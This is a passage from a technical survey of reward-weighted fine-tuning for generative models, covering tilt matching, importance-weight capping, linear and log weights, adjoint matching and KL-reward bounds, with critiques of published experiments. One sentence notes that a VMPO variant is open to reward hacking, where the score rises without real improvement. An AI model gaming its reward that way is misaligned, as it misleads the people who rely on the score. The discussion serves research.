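$$\frac{\partial b_a(x_t)}{\partial a} = \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[rT \mid x_t] - b_a(x_t)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[r \mid x_t] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_a}(T, r \mid x_t).$$

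Potaptchik and colleagues call this the covariance ODE. The output moves toward targets with higher rewards and does not change at inputs where target and reward are uncorrelated. In the earlier example with two clean samples, where the targets are −1 and +1 and the rewards 0 and 1, the covariance is (1 − b_a²)/2. The output starts at 0, initially rises at a rate of one half, and slows as it nears +1. The solution is b_a = tanh(a/2), which is 0.76 at a = 2, matching the direct calculation.

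For a step of finite size, the higher derivatives matter too. They follow from writing the identity as

$$b_{a+h}(x_t) = \frac{\partial}{\partial s}\log \mathbb{E}_{p_a}\big[e^{sT + hr} \mid x_t\big]\Big|_{s=0}$$

and expanding in powers of h. The coefficient of hⁿ/n! is the joint cumulant of T with n copies of the reward. Joint cumulants extend the covariance to more than two variables. The one for n = 2 is the conditional mean of (T − b_a)(r − r̄)², where r̄ is the mean reward given x_t, so it is positive if the target tends to be high when the reward is extreme in either direction.

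If T and r are jointly normal given x_t, every term beyond the covariance vanishes, and the first-order formula is exact for any h. Otherwise, the series may not converge. For example, the expansion of tanh(h/2) diverges once h exceeds π, although the ratio it came from is finite and smooth for all real h.

### An approximate update and an exact one

The covariance equation suggests a training method called Explicit Tilt Matching. The program regresses, without weights, on the target

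$$b_a(x_t) + h\,r(x)\,\big(T - b_a(x_t)\big),$$

whose mean given x_t is b_a plus h times the covariance. Each step misses the higher cumulants, an error of order h², so the error over the whole path is of order h. Going from tilt 0 to tilt 2 in the two-sample example, one explicit step gives an output of 1.00, two give 0.875, four give 0.812 and eight give 0.785, compared with the correct 0.762. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error. A single step of size 3 would give 1.5, which no mixture of the targets −1 and +1 can produce.

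Implicit Tilt Matching has no discretisation error at any step size, but a program cannot store its targets as it could with the explicit version. Potaptchik and colleagues judged the two versions equally simple and used the implicit one in all their experiments. They also considered a single network that takes a as an extra input and learns the covariance equation for all tilts at once. This would also remove the discretisation error, but it requires derivatives with respect to a, and training would still have to increase a gradually from 0 to obtain samples.

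### A test on a Gaussian mixture

*Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* derives the explicit update for diffusion models, with the score in place of the velocity, and calls Tilt Matching essentially the same method. Its test problem, which has an exact answer, starts from an equal mixture of two Gaussians in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with variance ½ in each direction. The reward is four times the vertical coordinate. At λ = 1 the tilt moves both Gaussians up by two units and changes nothing else. The reward's standard deviation is 2.83, so a single weighted step would have an M of e^8, about 3,000. The paper divides the tilt into 20 to 200 steps, with 1,000 samples per step.

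| Steps | Negative log-likelihood | Squared error of the mean | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.48 | 1.67 | 63 |
| 50 | 6.94 | 2.20 | 157 |
| 100 | 7.23 | 2.16 | 332 |
| 200 | 6.34 | 1.59 | 645 |

The reported values are close to those expected from an untuned model, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that the method recovers the target at all four settings. A perfect model of the target would have a negative log-likelihood of 2.84, while an exact model of the base distribution would score 6.84 on the target. The squared error of the base model's mean, averaged over the two coordinates, would be 2. Perhaps the tuning failed, or perhaps the evaluation compared the tuned models with the base distribution by mistake.

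The test also couldn't have shown a benefit from more steps. The reward is linear and the vertical coordinate is normal given x_t, so the higher joint cumulants vanish and the first-order update is exact even with a single step. Any differences between the four rows come from noise and training error. The paper leaves open how to choose the number of steps.

### Choosing the step size

One sensible rule is to fix the effective sample size. Within a step,

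$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} \approx \frac{1}{M_a(h)} \approx e^{-h^2 K''(a)},$$

so keeping ESS/n at a chosen value ρ requires

$$h \approx \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\rho)}{K''(a)}}.$$

For ρ = ½, the step is 0.83 divided by the current standard deviation of the reward. Finding it does not require K. The program draws a batch from the current model, scores it, and computes the ESS of the weights e^{hr} for different values of h. The ESS falls as h grows, so bisection finds the step without more samples.

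When rewards are normally distributed, all steps have the same size, and reaching λσ = 4 takes five steps. When rewards approach a maximum, their variance shrinks, so the steps can grow. For example, if the base rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, K(a) is close to a − log a at strong tilts, and each step can multiply the tilt by 3.4 while keeping an ESS of half the batch. Four steps are then enough to go from a = 10 to a = 1,000.

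Potaptchik and colleagues mention the ESS as a guide to the step size but warn that it can take a lot of compute, because it often requires the divergence of the learned velocity field. Their warning applies to the ESS of the model's samples relative to the true tilted distribution, because that ESS depends on the model's own density. The ESS of the step weights is calculated on the assumption that the current model already matches p_a, so it needs only rewards and takes little compute. Because of that assumption, it can't detect accumulated training error.

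Guo and colleagues instead limit the estimated KL divergence from the current model to the next target. The two rules are equivalent when rewards are normally distributed, because then ESS/n = e^{−2KL}. An ESS of half the batch therefore corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.35 nats.

Both rules fail when a batch contains no successes, because the ESS then equals n for any h. The program would then take the whole remaining tilt in one step and record that it had reached λ, even though the model had not changed. An upper limit on h, or a minimum number of successes per batch, would prevent this.

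### The maze and Countdown tests

Chen and colleagues used fixed steps. Large steps led to collapse in the maze but not on Countdown. In the maze, the reward of a valid path is its smallest distance from the centre, counted in horizontal and vertical moves and divided by 20. An invalid path scores −0.4. The starting model, with 8.9 million parameters, produced valid paths 31 per cent of the time. The caption of their results lists only three of the four combinations of c and h, so the two effects may not be fully separable.

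The combination that avoided collapse, c = 1 and h = 2.5, also gave the highest rewards, the most valid paths and the best coverage. Coverage is the number of cells that all sampled paths visit divided by the number on the longest path. The larger step, h = 7.5, weights paths much more aggressively. A path that keeps a distance of 20 from the centre outweighs an invalid one by a factor of 33 at h = 2.5 and about 36,000 at h = 7.5. Among valid paths, one with a reward of 1 outweighs one with a reward of 0.5 by a factor of 3.5 at h = 2.5 and 43 at h = 7.5.

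A stronger tilt should itself reduce coverage, since it favours the outermost paths. But the team plotted coverage against the total tilt reached, and every setting has the same target at the same total tilt, so the extra loss of diversity comes from training. The control variate may also have helped with invalid paths. At h = 2.5 an invalid path has a weight of 0.37, so training with c = 1 lowers the probability of its tokens, while plain weighting still raises it, though by less than for paths with larger weights.

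When we explained earlier why Countdown tolerates large steps, we assumed a pass-or-fail reward. The actual reward is close to that. A correct expression gets 1, one that uses the right numbers but misses the target gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0. At h = 6 the corresponding weights are 403, 1.8 and 1. If we ignore the small partial reward and use the untuned model's success rate of 16.8 per cent, we can calculate the effect of each step size.

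| h | M(h) | Success rate after one exact step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 48% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 6 | 5.8 | 99% |
| 12 | 5.95 | over 99.99% |

M hardly changes between 6 and 12, as expected from the earlier explanation. But even a step of 6, the best of the four sizes, is not enough on its own for the harder puzzles. If a puzzle's success rate is one in a thousand, one exact step of 6 raises it to only 29 per cent, and a second raises it to 99 per cent.

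Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results at small h to errors that accumulate when each round trains too briefly, and the weaker results at large h to targets that are too far away. The first explanation is plausible. The second fits the maze better than Countdown, where the targets for h = 6 and h = 12 are nearly the same on most puzzles. Each setting has only one fine-tuning curve, so the difference between the curves could also be chance.

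### Reweighting without a fixed total

Fan and colleagues studied a program that repeatedly draws samples from its current flow model and trains on them with weights e^{hr}. After N rounds of perfect training, the total tilt is Nh. Because the tilt grows with every round, small steps are safe only if they eventually stop.

They show that the distribution then collapses onto the highest reward. The argument is short. Let A be the set of samples with rewards within ε/2 of the maximum r_max, and B the set with rewards more than ε below it. After N rounds, the unnormalised mass of B is at most e^{Nh(r_max − ε)}, and that of A is at least p(A)e^{Nh(r_max − ε/2)}. So

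$$\frac{p_{Nh}(B)}{p_{Nh}(A)} \le \frac{e^{-Nh\varepsilon/2}}{p(A)},$$

which goes to zero for every ε. If A has a base probability of one in a thousand, with h = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ratio is at most 1 per cent after 230 rounds.

Fan and colleagues describe the limit as a single best sample, which is right only if the maximum is unique. With a pass-or-fail reward, the limit is the base model restricted to correct answers, in their original proportions. The exact tilt preserves those proportions, so if such a program still ends up producing one answer over and over, the likelier cause is the random walk described above. That walk continues as long as the rounds do and can eventually eliminate one kind of correct answer after another.

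The simplest remedy is to count the steps and stop at λ. Guo and colleagues build the stopping point into the objective. Each round maximises the usual penalised reward minus a further penalty, (1/η) times the KL divergence from the new model to the previous one. If the previous model is at tilt a, the solution is at tilt

$$\frac{a + \eta\lambda}{1 + \eta}.$$

With η = 1, each round covers half the remaining distance to λ, so the tilts are λ/2, 3λ/4, 7λ/8 and so on, and never exceed λ.

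Their weights also include the ratio of the base model's probability to the current model's, so later rounds can correct earlier training errors. For a masked model, the program only has to compute the probability of the sequence of unmaskings it sampled, which is a product of known numbers. These ratios add noise, and they can't bring back a kind of sample that the current model no longer produces.

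Fan and colleagues chose a different remedy, a penalty of α times the squared distance between the new velocity field f and that of the original model, b_0. They justify it with a bound on the Wasserstein-2 distance, the version that averages squared travel distances. Start two flows from the same noise. If one of the fields changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gap between the two paths grows at most exponentially, and

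$$W_2^2 \le e^{2L}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_t) - b_0(x_t)\|^2\,dt.$$

The bound is valid but can be very loose, since L = 5 already gives a factor of 22,000.

Fan and colleagues give a formula for the distribution that the penalised training reaches, in which the penalty enters as an exponential factor, like a second reward. The formula rests on a general theorem that training on any loss multiplies the data distribution by e^{−γ·loss}, for some positive constant γ. Their proofs of that theorem simply identify the loss with a negative reward or an energy. The theorem can't be right as stated. In ordinary flow matching, the loss stays positive and differs between samples even after perfect training, so the theorem would imply that the model doesn't learn its own training distribution.

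One can find the actual minimiser by setting the gradient at each input to zero:

$$f(x_t) = \frac{W\,b_{a+h}(x_t) + \alpha\,b_0(x_t)}{W + \alpha}, \qquad W = \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[w \mid x_t].$$

It is a weighted average of the next tilt's output and the original one. In *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models*, Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee (2026) prove a similar averaging rule for training on samples from a known target. They lower the penalty to zero over time so that the model ends at the target.

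With α fixed, the average does prevent collapse. Suppose a model generates a single token, which succeeds with probability one half, and trains with the squared error, h = 1 and α = 1. The first formula without a penalty would drive the success rate to 1, but with the penalty it settles at 79 per cent. With more than two possible tokens, the limit is

$$q(x) = \frac{\alpha\,p(x)}{\alpha + \bar w - w(x)},$$

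where w̄ is the mean weight under q. This is generally not an exponential tilt of the base model for any λ. The strength of the penalty also depends on the zero of the reward, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies the weights but not α.

In the experiments, the penalty preserved variety. Fan and colleagues tuned a generator of handwritten digits to produce only even ones. The reward was a classifier's probability of "even" minus its probability of "odd". With h = 10 and no penalty, the images became nearly identical. Raising α to 0.8 restored variety and lowered the reward only slightly. On small photographs, with compressibility as the reward, raising α from 0 to 1 steadily moved the model back toward the original and lowered the reward, as expected.

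They also tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator, on the prompt "a cat in the sky". The reward was the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text. RAFT and ReFT are two other methods that train on a model's own samples. Diversity is the average distance between the CLIP representations of 64 sampled images.

| Method | CLIP score, no penalty | Diversity, no penalty | CLIP score, with penalty | Diversity, with penalty |
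|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weighting | 33.63 | 3.47 | 35.46 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 | 32.03 | 3.63 |

The untuned model had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity of 4.78. For all three methods, the penalty raised both the reward and the diversity. A pure trade-off between the two would have lowered the reward, so the unpenalised runs had probably lost their variety early and were repeating good images rather than the highest-scoring ones.

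## Estimators that avoid exponential weights

Small steps keep e^{hr} close to 1, but every method so far weights samples by an exponential of the reward. Several other methods use a function that grows more slowly, or no weights at all. They are less noisy, but some learn a different distribution, and others require information that importance weights don't need, such as the model's log-probabilities or the gradient of the reward.

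### Capping the weights

The simplest remedy is to replace every weight above some cap τ with τ itself. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) credits this method, truncated importance sampling, to a 2008 paper by Ionides. For a reward weight, the cap can be moved into the exponent:

$$\min(e^{\lambda r}, \tau) = e^{\lambda \min(r,\, r_c)}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\log\tau}{\lambda}.$$

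A network trained on capped weights therefore learns the exact tilt for the capped reward min(r, r_c). Samples with rewards above r_c keep the proportions relative to one another that they had under the base model. Capping divides the weight of a sample with reward r > r_c by e^{λ(r − r_c)}, so the highest-reward samples lose the most influence.

The bias in the average of a function f follows from the fact that w(f − f̄) has mean zero under the base model:

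$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[\min(w,\tau) f]}{\mathbb{E}_p[\min(w,\tau)]} - \bar f = -\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(w-\tau)_+\,(f-\bar f)]}{\mathbb{E}_p[\min(w,\tau)]},$$

where (w − τ)₊ is the amount by which a weight exceeds the cap, or zero. The bias vanishes if f is unrelated to the reward, and it is negative if f is the reward itself. The table gives exact values for normal rewards at λσ = 3, with rewards measured in standard deviations above the base mean.

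| Reward at the cap | Base samples above it | Share of the tilted distribution above it | Mean reward learned | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 98% | 1.17 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 1.83 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 2.41 | 57 |
| no cap | – | – | 3.00 | 8,103 |

The second cap changes the weight of only one base sample in 44, but it removes nearly all the noise and about 40 per cent of the gain in reward. A weaker tilt with the same mean reward of 1.83 would have an M of 28, so capping reaches that mean with less noise. Capping also gives a larger KL divergence, because an exponential tilt has the smallest divergence of any distribution with its mean reward. The cap that Vehtari and colleagues tested, √n times the mean weight, is close to the one in the third row when n is 10,000. This cap rises with n, so its bias eventually disappears.

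*Distilling Importance Sampling* reports that training with capped weights still finds good proposal distributions. A proposal only has to be near its target because later importance weights can correct the remaining mismatch, but a fine-tuned generator usually gets no such correction.

*Coarse-Grained Boltzmann Generators* (2026) discards the 1 per cent of samples with the largest weights. For small peptides this greatly improved the estimates, while discarding 10 to 20 per cent maximised the ESS but biased the results. There, a very large weight may only mean that the model's density is wrong at one point. With reward weights, however, the top 1 per cent are the samples with the highest rewards, and at λσ = 3 they make up 75 per cent of the tilted distribution.

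*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) avoids the bias of capped weights by setting a minimum for the average weight in the self-normalised estimator's denominator. This minimum takes effect only in rare batches with an unusually small average weight, and it does not limit the influence of a few dominant weights.

### Clipping in language-model training

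Programs that train language models by reinforcement learning also clip "importance ratios", but these differ from exponential weights. The ratio is ρ(x) = q_new(x)/q_old(x), where q_old is the model that produced the sample and q_new is the model after some updates. It doesn't include the reward, and its mean under q_old is 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, multiplies ρ by the reward minus a baseline. A sample stops contributing to the gradient once ρ exceeds 1 + ε if its reward is above the baseline, or once ρ falls below 1 − ε if its reward is below the baseline. A typical ε is 0.2.

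Once training converges, the old and new models assign the same probabilities, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. A cap on reward weights still distorts the distribution at that point. Reward weights also differ from these ratios in size. At λσ = 3, a sample one standard deviation above the mean reward has 403 times the weight of a sample one standard deviation below it.

In practice the ratios are not exactly 1 even before the first update, because many systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, found that for a language model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05, a quarter of the usual clipping range, on 11.5 per cent of sampled tokens.

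### Linear weights

For a small step h from tilt a, let r̄ be the current mean reward. Dividing the weight by its mean and expanding gives

$$\frac{e^{hr}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[e^{hr}]} = 1 + h(r - \bar r) + \frac{h^2}{2}\Big[(r-\bar r)^2 - K''(a)\Big] + \dots$$

The gradient of a weighted log-likelihood is E[w s(x)], where s(x) is the gradient of the current model's log-probability. If we replace w with the first two terms, 1 + h(r − r̄), the 1 drops out because s(x) has mean zero. This leaves h E[(r − r̄)s(x)], which is the policy gradient with the mean reward as its baseline, so ordinary reinforcement learning is weighted training with linear weights.

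The relative variance of linear weights is h²K″(a), which grows only quadratically with the step h. Their error comes from the terms they omit. Linear weights raise the mean reward by hK″(a), while the exact tilt raises it by a further h²K‴(a)/2 plus smaller terms. For a pass-or-fail reward with a success rate of 10 per cent, a step of h = 1 raises the rate to 19 per cent with linear weights and 23 per cent with the exact tilt. A step of h = 3 raises it to 37 per cent with linear weights and 69 per cent with the exact tilt.

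For normal rewards the mean comes out exactly right at any h, but the distribution does not. The mean squared difference between the exact and linear normalised weights is

$$e^{h^2\sigma^2} - 1 - h^2\sigma^2,$$

which is 0.034 at hσ = 0.5 and about 8,093 at hσ = 3. Linear weights are also negative for rewards more than 1/(hσ) standard deviations below the mean. That applies to 2.3 per cent of samples at hσ = 0.5 and to 37 per cent at hσ = 3. A large linear step therefore has no probability distribution as its target, and the method needs many small steps, like the explicit update described earlier.

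Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, use linear weights without dividing the tilt into steps. Their program samples x from the current model, adds noise as in ordinary training, and regresses the network f on the target

$$b_0(x_t) + \lambda\, r(x)\,\big(T - f(x_t)\big),$$

where b_0 is the original model and the program treats the f in the target as a constant. Training comes to rest when f differs from b_0 by λ times the covariance of target and reward under the model's own samples. The exact difference is the integral of that covariance along the whole path from tilt 0 to tilt λ. The method thus replaces an average over the path by the value at its end. Bergmeister and colleagues show that this is exact for a Gaussian base model with a linear reward, and otherwise correct to first order in the reward.

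In the two-sample example with targets −1 and +1, the method would come to rest at

$$f = \frac{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2} - 1}{\lambda}.$$

That is 0.236 at λ = 0.5, close to the correct 0.245, but 0.618 at λ = 2, well below the correct 0.762. It is too low because the covariance shrinks as the better sample gets more of the weight.

Bergmeister and colleagues drop the gradient of the penalty that has yet to accrue along the generation path. They also examined estimators that keep this term, but these either have high variance or require simulating noisy paths and differentiating along them. The approximation works well in practice. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, the method matched the peak reward of Flow-GRPO, a policy gradient method for flow models, in 34 to 50 times fewer training steps. This comparison does not measure how close the model came to p_λ.

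### The variance of the log weights

The logarithm of a reward weight is λr, so its variance is λ² times the variance of the reward. For normal rewards at λσ = 3, the log weight has variance 9, while the weights themselves have relative variance 8,102. For exponentially distributed rewards, the variance of the log weight is λ², which is finite even when the variance of the weights is infinite.

A program can't simply average log weights in place of weights, as the result would be a mean reward instead of a tilt. Variance Minimisation Policy Optimisation (VMPO), which Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, introduced in February 2026, uses them as a loss. Let q be the model in training, and define

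$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{q(x)}.$$

This is the log of the weight that would reweight samples from q to match the tilt. The loss is half its variance over some set of samples. If the variance is zero, ℓ is a constant, so q is proportional to p(x)e^{λr(x)} and must be the tilt, and the constant is K(λ). The samples can come from any distribution that covers everything the base model can produce.

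If q has reached the partial tilt p_a, then ℓ is (λ − a)r plus a constant, and its variance is (λ − a)²K″(a). The noise therefore shrinks as the model approaches its target, whereas in weighted regression it persists even when the model matches the target.

Differentiating the loss with the set of samples held fixed gives −Cov(ℓ, s). Ou and colleagues prove that this equals the gradient of KL(q‖p_λ) if the samples come from q. It is then the policy gradient for the penalised reward, with the mean as a baseline, so with fresh samples the method is ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning. At a partial tilt, the gradient and its noise are both proportional to λ − a, so a stronger tilt doesn't make the gradient's direction noisier, although the model has to change more.

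However, a low variance can be misleading, like a high ESS. For the problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts, a typical batch contains only failures, so the loss is zero even though the model hasn't changed.

The method also requires log q(x). A language model that writes one token at a time can compute it, and Ou and colleagues point out that GVPO and FlowRL, two methods for such models, minimise closely related losses. Because a diffusion model cannot compute it, VMPO splits the log weight into one term for each denoising step, where the probabilities are known Gaussians. The variance of a sum of N terms is at most N times the sum of their variances, so small variances at every step imply a small variance overall.

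The split makes zero variance much harder to reach because each step needs a reward for a half-finished image. The exact tilt has zero variance at every step only if that reward, multiplied by λ, equals log E_p[w | x_t], the same quantity that was hard to estimate in weighted regression. One version of VMPO, called Diff, approximates that reward by the reward of the predicted clean image. The other, R2G, gives every step an equal share of the final reward. Its variance cannot reach zero at the early steps, because the final reward is still random then.

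Ou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, using HPSv2, a learned score of human preference, as the reward. They compared VMPO with GRPO, a policy gradient method that uses the average reward of a group as its baseline. They measured diversity with a DreamSim score, which is higher when the images for a prompt differ more.

| Model | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
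| Untuned | 0.237 | 0.439 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.322 |
| VMPO, R2G | 0.272 | 0.367 |
| VMPO, Diff | 0.282 | 0.292 |

R2G did slightly better than GRPO on the reward and clearly better on diversity. Diff reached the highest reward but had the least diversity, and Ou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to reward hacking, in which the score rises without a real improvement. With a second reward, ImageReward, Diff scored 0.47, GRPO 0.25 and R2G 0.17. On a larger model, Diff raised the accuracy of text rendered in images from 0.59 to 0.91, close to the 0.92 that Flow-GRPO reached with larger batches and more GPUs. The experiments didn't measure gradient noise, so they don't show whether lower variance caused the gains.

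### Following the gradient of the reward

If the reward is a differentiable function of the sample, its gradient shows how to improve each sample, and the program needs no weights. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, treat fine-tuning as a control problem. A generator turns noise into a sample along a random path, and the fine-tuned model adds a push u to it:

$$dX_t = \big[F(X_t,t) + \gamma(t)\,u(X_t,t)\big]dt + \gamma(t)\,dB_t,$$

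where F is the base model's drift, B_t is Brownian motion and γ(t) sets the amount of noise. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda r(X_1) - \tfrac12\int_0^1\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt\Big].$$

By Girsanov's theorem, the average penalty on the push equals the KL divergence between the new and the old distribution of paths. The objective is therefore the penalised reward defined at the start, multiplied by λ and applied to paths.

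A penalty on paths doesn't automatically give the right tilt for finished samples. If a sample depends on the noise it started from, each starting point gets its own normaliser, just as each prompt does in a language model. Starting points that lead to good samples then gain no probability. In a deterministic generator, the starting noise determines the sample, so the tilt would change nothing. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a "memoryless" noise schedule gives the right tilt. For the simple flow model described earlier, this schedule is γ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t, which is so large near t = 0 that the finished sample no longer depends on the starting noise. After training, the model can generate samples with any noise schedule, including none.

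The best push is γ(t) times the gradient of log E_p[w | x_t]. One could estimate it by weighting whole paths. With the memoryless schedule, the weight of a base path is e^{λr}/Z, so its variance depends on how the reward is distributed, as before. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reject path weighting on the grounds that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with dimension, but this does not hold for all reward tilts.

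Adjoint matching avoids the average of exponentials. The program generates paths with the current model, computes λ∇r at each finished sample, and carries this vector back along the path with the chain rule:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\nabla F(X_t,t)^\top g, \qquad g(1) = \lambda\nabla r(X_1).$$

It then regresses u on γ(t)g(t). The derivative of the full objective also has terms that involve the push itself. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leave them out and prove that the optimal push is still the only critical point. The target is proportional to λ, so for a given set of paths its variance grows like λ².

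However, the method requires the gradient ∇r. A program that checks whether an answer is correct has no useful gradient, and text is discrete, so it cannot be changed by small amounts. Each update also requires simulating a noisy path and running a backward pass along it. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) develops a version with a deterministic sampler, which is meant to be more efficient but no longer gives a formula for the final distribution.

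In *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (October 2026), Beyler and Bach question whether the tilt is a good target. In their example, the base model is an equal mixture of two Gaussian clusters with variances 0.25 and 0.5, both centred on the horizontal axis, and the reward favours points near that axis. The tilt narrows each cluster, as intended, but it also raises the tighter cluster's share of the probability from 50 per cent to as much as 59 per cent.

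Their remedy multiplies the penalty on the push by a factor that depends on time. (The "weighted" in the title refers to this factor, not to importance weights.) The broad outline of a generated image forms first and the details later, so a high penalty early on protects the outline. The only change to the algorithm is one line that divides the target by the factor. This also divides the target's variance by the factor squared, but the model no longer learns p_λ.

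Beyler and Bach tested this on handwritten digits, with brightness as the reward. Ordinary adjoint matching reached a brightness of 0.176 with 18.0 per cent zeros and 3.4 per cent ones, because zeros have more white pixels than ones. The weighted version reached 0.180 with 10.5 per cent zeros and 9.1 per cent ones. In the Gaussian example, the high cost preserved the balance when it lasted until at least the halfway point, but made little difference when it ended at t = 0.25, before the clusters had separated.

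### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, published in September 2026, replace the KL penalty itself. Their penalty is a transport cost similar to a Wasserstein distance. Let c(z, y) be the least effort needed to steer the base flow from starting noise z to a sample y, where effort is half the squared deviation from the base velocity, added up over time. They prove that the optimum treats each starting point separately:

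$$y^*(z) = \arg\max_y\,\big\{\lambda r(y) - c(z,y)\big\}.$$

This formula has no normaliser and no average of exponentials. Mammadov and colleagues call the result a Wasserstein-tilted flow. They show that a stochastic control problem like the one in adjoint matching reduces to this problem as the noise on the paths goes to zero.

However, transport targets a different distribution. An exponential tilt preserves the relative probabilities of samples with equal reward, but transport need not. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum would move each failing sample to the passing one that is easiest to reach, provided the transport cost is below λ, so passing samples near the boundary would become too common. Transport can also reach high rewards where the base model puts almost no probability, which is useful if the reward is reliable there but risky otherwise. Beyler and Bach discuss a simpler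 version that penalises the squared distance each sample moves, and warn that with the brightness reward it would turn the digits' black background grey.

For training, Mammadov and colleagues use a flow map, a network that jumps from any time on a path to any later time in one evaluation. Their estimate of the objective from a given point is random only because they measure the effort at one randomly chosen time. On a text-to-image model, the method reached an HPSv2 score of 0.398, compared with 0.357 for adjoint matching and 0.303 for Flow-GRPO. It matched adjoint matching's best score with 47 times less computation and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less. These figures exclude the computation needed to make the flow map, and the large experiments use a simplified reward gradient that the theory doesn't cover.

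### The methods on one normal reward

To compare the methods, let the base model produce a single standard normal number x, with reward σx. The drift F is then linear in x, so the chain rule multiplies the reward gradient by the same factor on every path. The target of adjoint matching has no noise at all, whatever the value of λ. The transport problem can also be solved by hand. Its solution moves every sample up by

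$$\lambda\sigma\int_0^1\frac{dt}{(1-t)^2+t^2} = \frac{\pi}{2}\,\lambda\sigma,$$

while the exponential tilt moves the distribution up by λσ. For this reward, the Wasserstein tilt is just an exponential tilt with λ 57 per cent larger.

In the table, noise means the relative variance of the weights for the first three methods, the variance of the log weights at the start of training for the fourth, and the variance of the regression target for the last two. The mean reward is in standard deviations above the base mean.

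| Method | Noise, λσ = 0.5 | Noise, λσ = 3 | Mean reward, λσ = 0.5 | Mean reward, λσ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 0.28 | 8,102 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Weights capped at a reward of 2 | 0.24 | 9.5 | 0.47 | 1.83 |
| Linear weights | 0.25 | 9 | 0.50 | 3.00, with negative weights |
| Log weights | 0.25 | 9 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Adjoint matching | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Wasserstein tilt | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 4.71 |

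At λσ = 0.5 there is little reason to avoid exponential weights, since capped, linear and log weights are almost as noisy. At λσ = 3 exponential weights are far noisier than the alternatives. The zeros in the last two rows depend on the reward having the same slope everywhere. If the slope varied between samples, the adjoint matching target would be noisy. With a pass-or-fail reward, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so neither gradient method would learn anything, while the noise of exponential weights would stay bounded.

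## What a stronger tilt gains in reward

A tilt of strength λ raises the mean reward from K′(0) to K′(λ). For normally distributed rewards, the gain is λσ² and the KL divergence is λ²σ²/2, so the gain equals σ√(2KL). The table lists this gain alongside the drawbacks from earlier sections.

| λσ | Gain (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | ESS as a share of n | e^KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
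| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 78% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.012% | 90 |

Raising λσ from 1 to 2 adds one standard deviation of reward and divides the ESS by 20. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds the same amount of reward but divides the ESS by 148.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the gain that holds for any reward distribution:

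$$K'(\lambda) - K'(0) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\lambda)\Big].$$

The first divergence is λK′(λ) − K(λ) and the second is K(λ) − λK′(0), so K(λ) cancels when we add the two. For the four equally likely rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, the divergences at λ = 1 are 0.44 and 0.55, and their sum is the gain of 0.99 found at the start.

Could a cleverer training method gain more at the same KL divergence? The penalised reward of any distribution q is at most K(λ)/λ, so for every positive λ

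$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + K(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

With normal rewards, minimizing the right side over λ shows that the gain is at most σ√(2KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound for all sub-Gaussian rewards, meaning those whose K never exceeds that of a normal reward with the same mean and variance parameter σ². A larger gain requires a base model whose rewards have a heavier upper tail, and for such tails Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. For example, exponentially distributed rewards allow a gain of 6.5 standard deviations at 4.5 nats, compared with 3 for normal rewards, but this takes a tilt of λ = 0.87, where the weights have infinite variance.

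### How far one reweighting can go

A single batch of n samples can represent a tilt only if n is at least about e^KL. For normal rewards, setting the KL divergence to log n gives a gain of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

This is also roughly the largest reward in the batch, which no weighted average can exceed. Doubling the gain requires multiplying log n by four, which means raising n to the fourth power. By this formula, doubling the gain that 100 samples can support requires 100 million samples.

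The formula overestimates the gain at ordinary sample sizes. For n = 100 it gives 3.03 standard deviations, but the best of 100 normal rewards is on average only 2.51 above the mean. Doubling 2.51 takes about 2 million samples, which is closer to 100³ than to 100⁴. The power approaches four only slowly as n grows.

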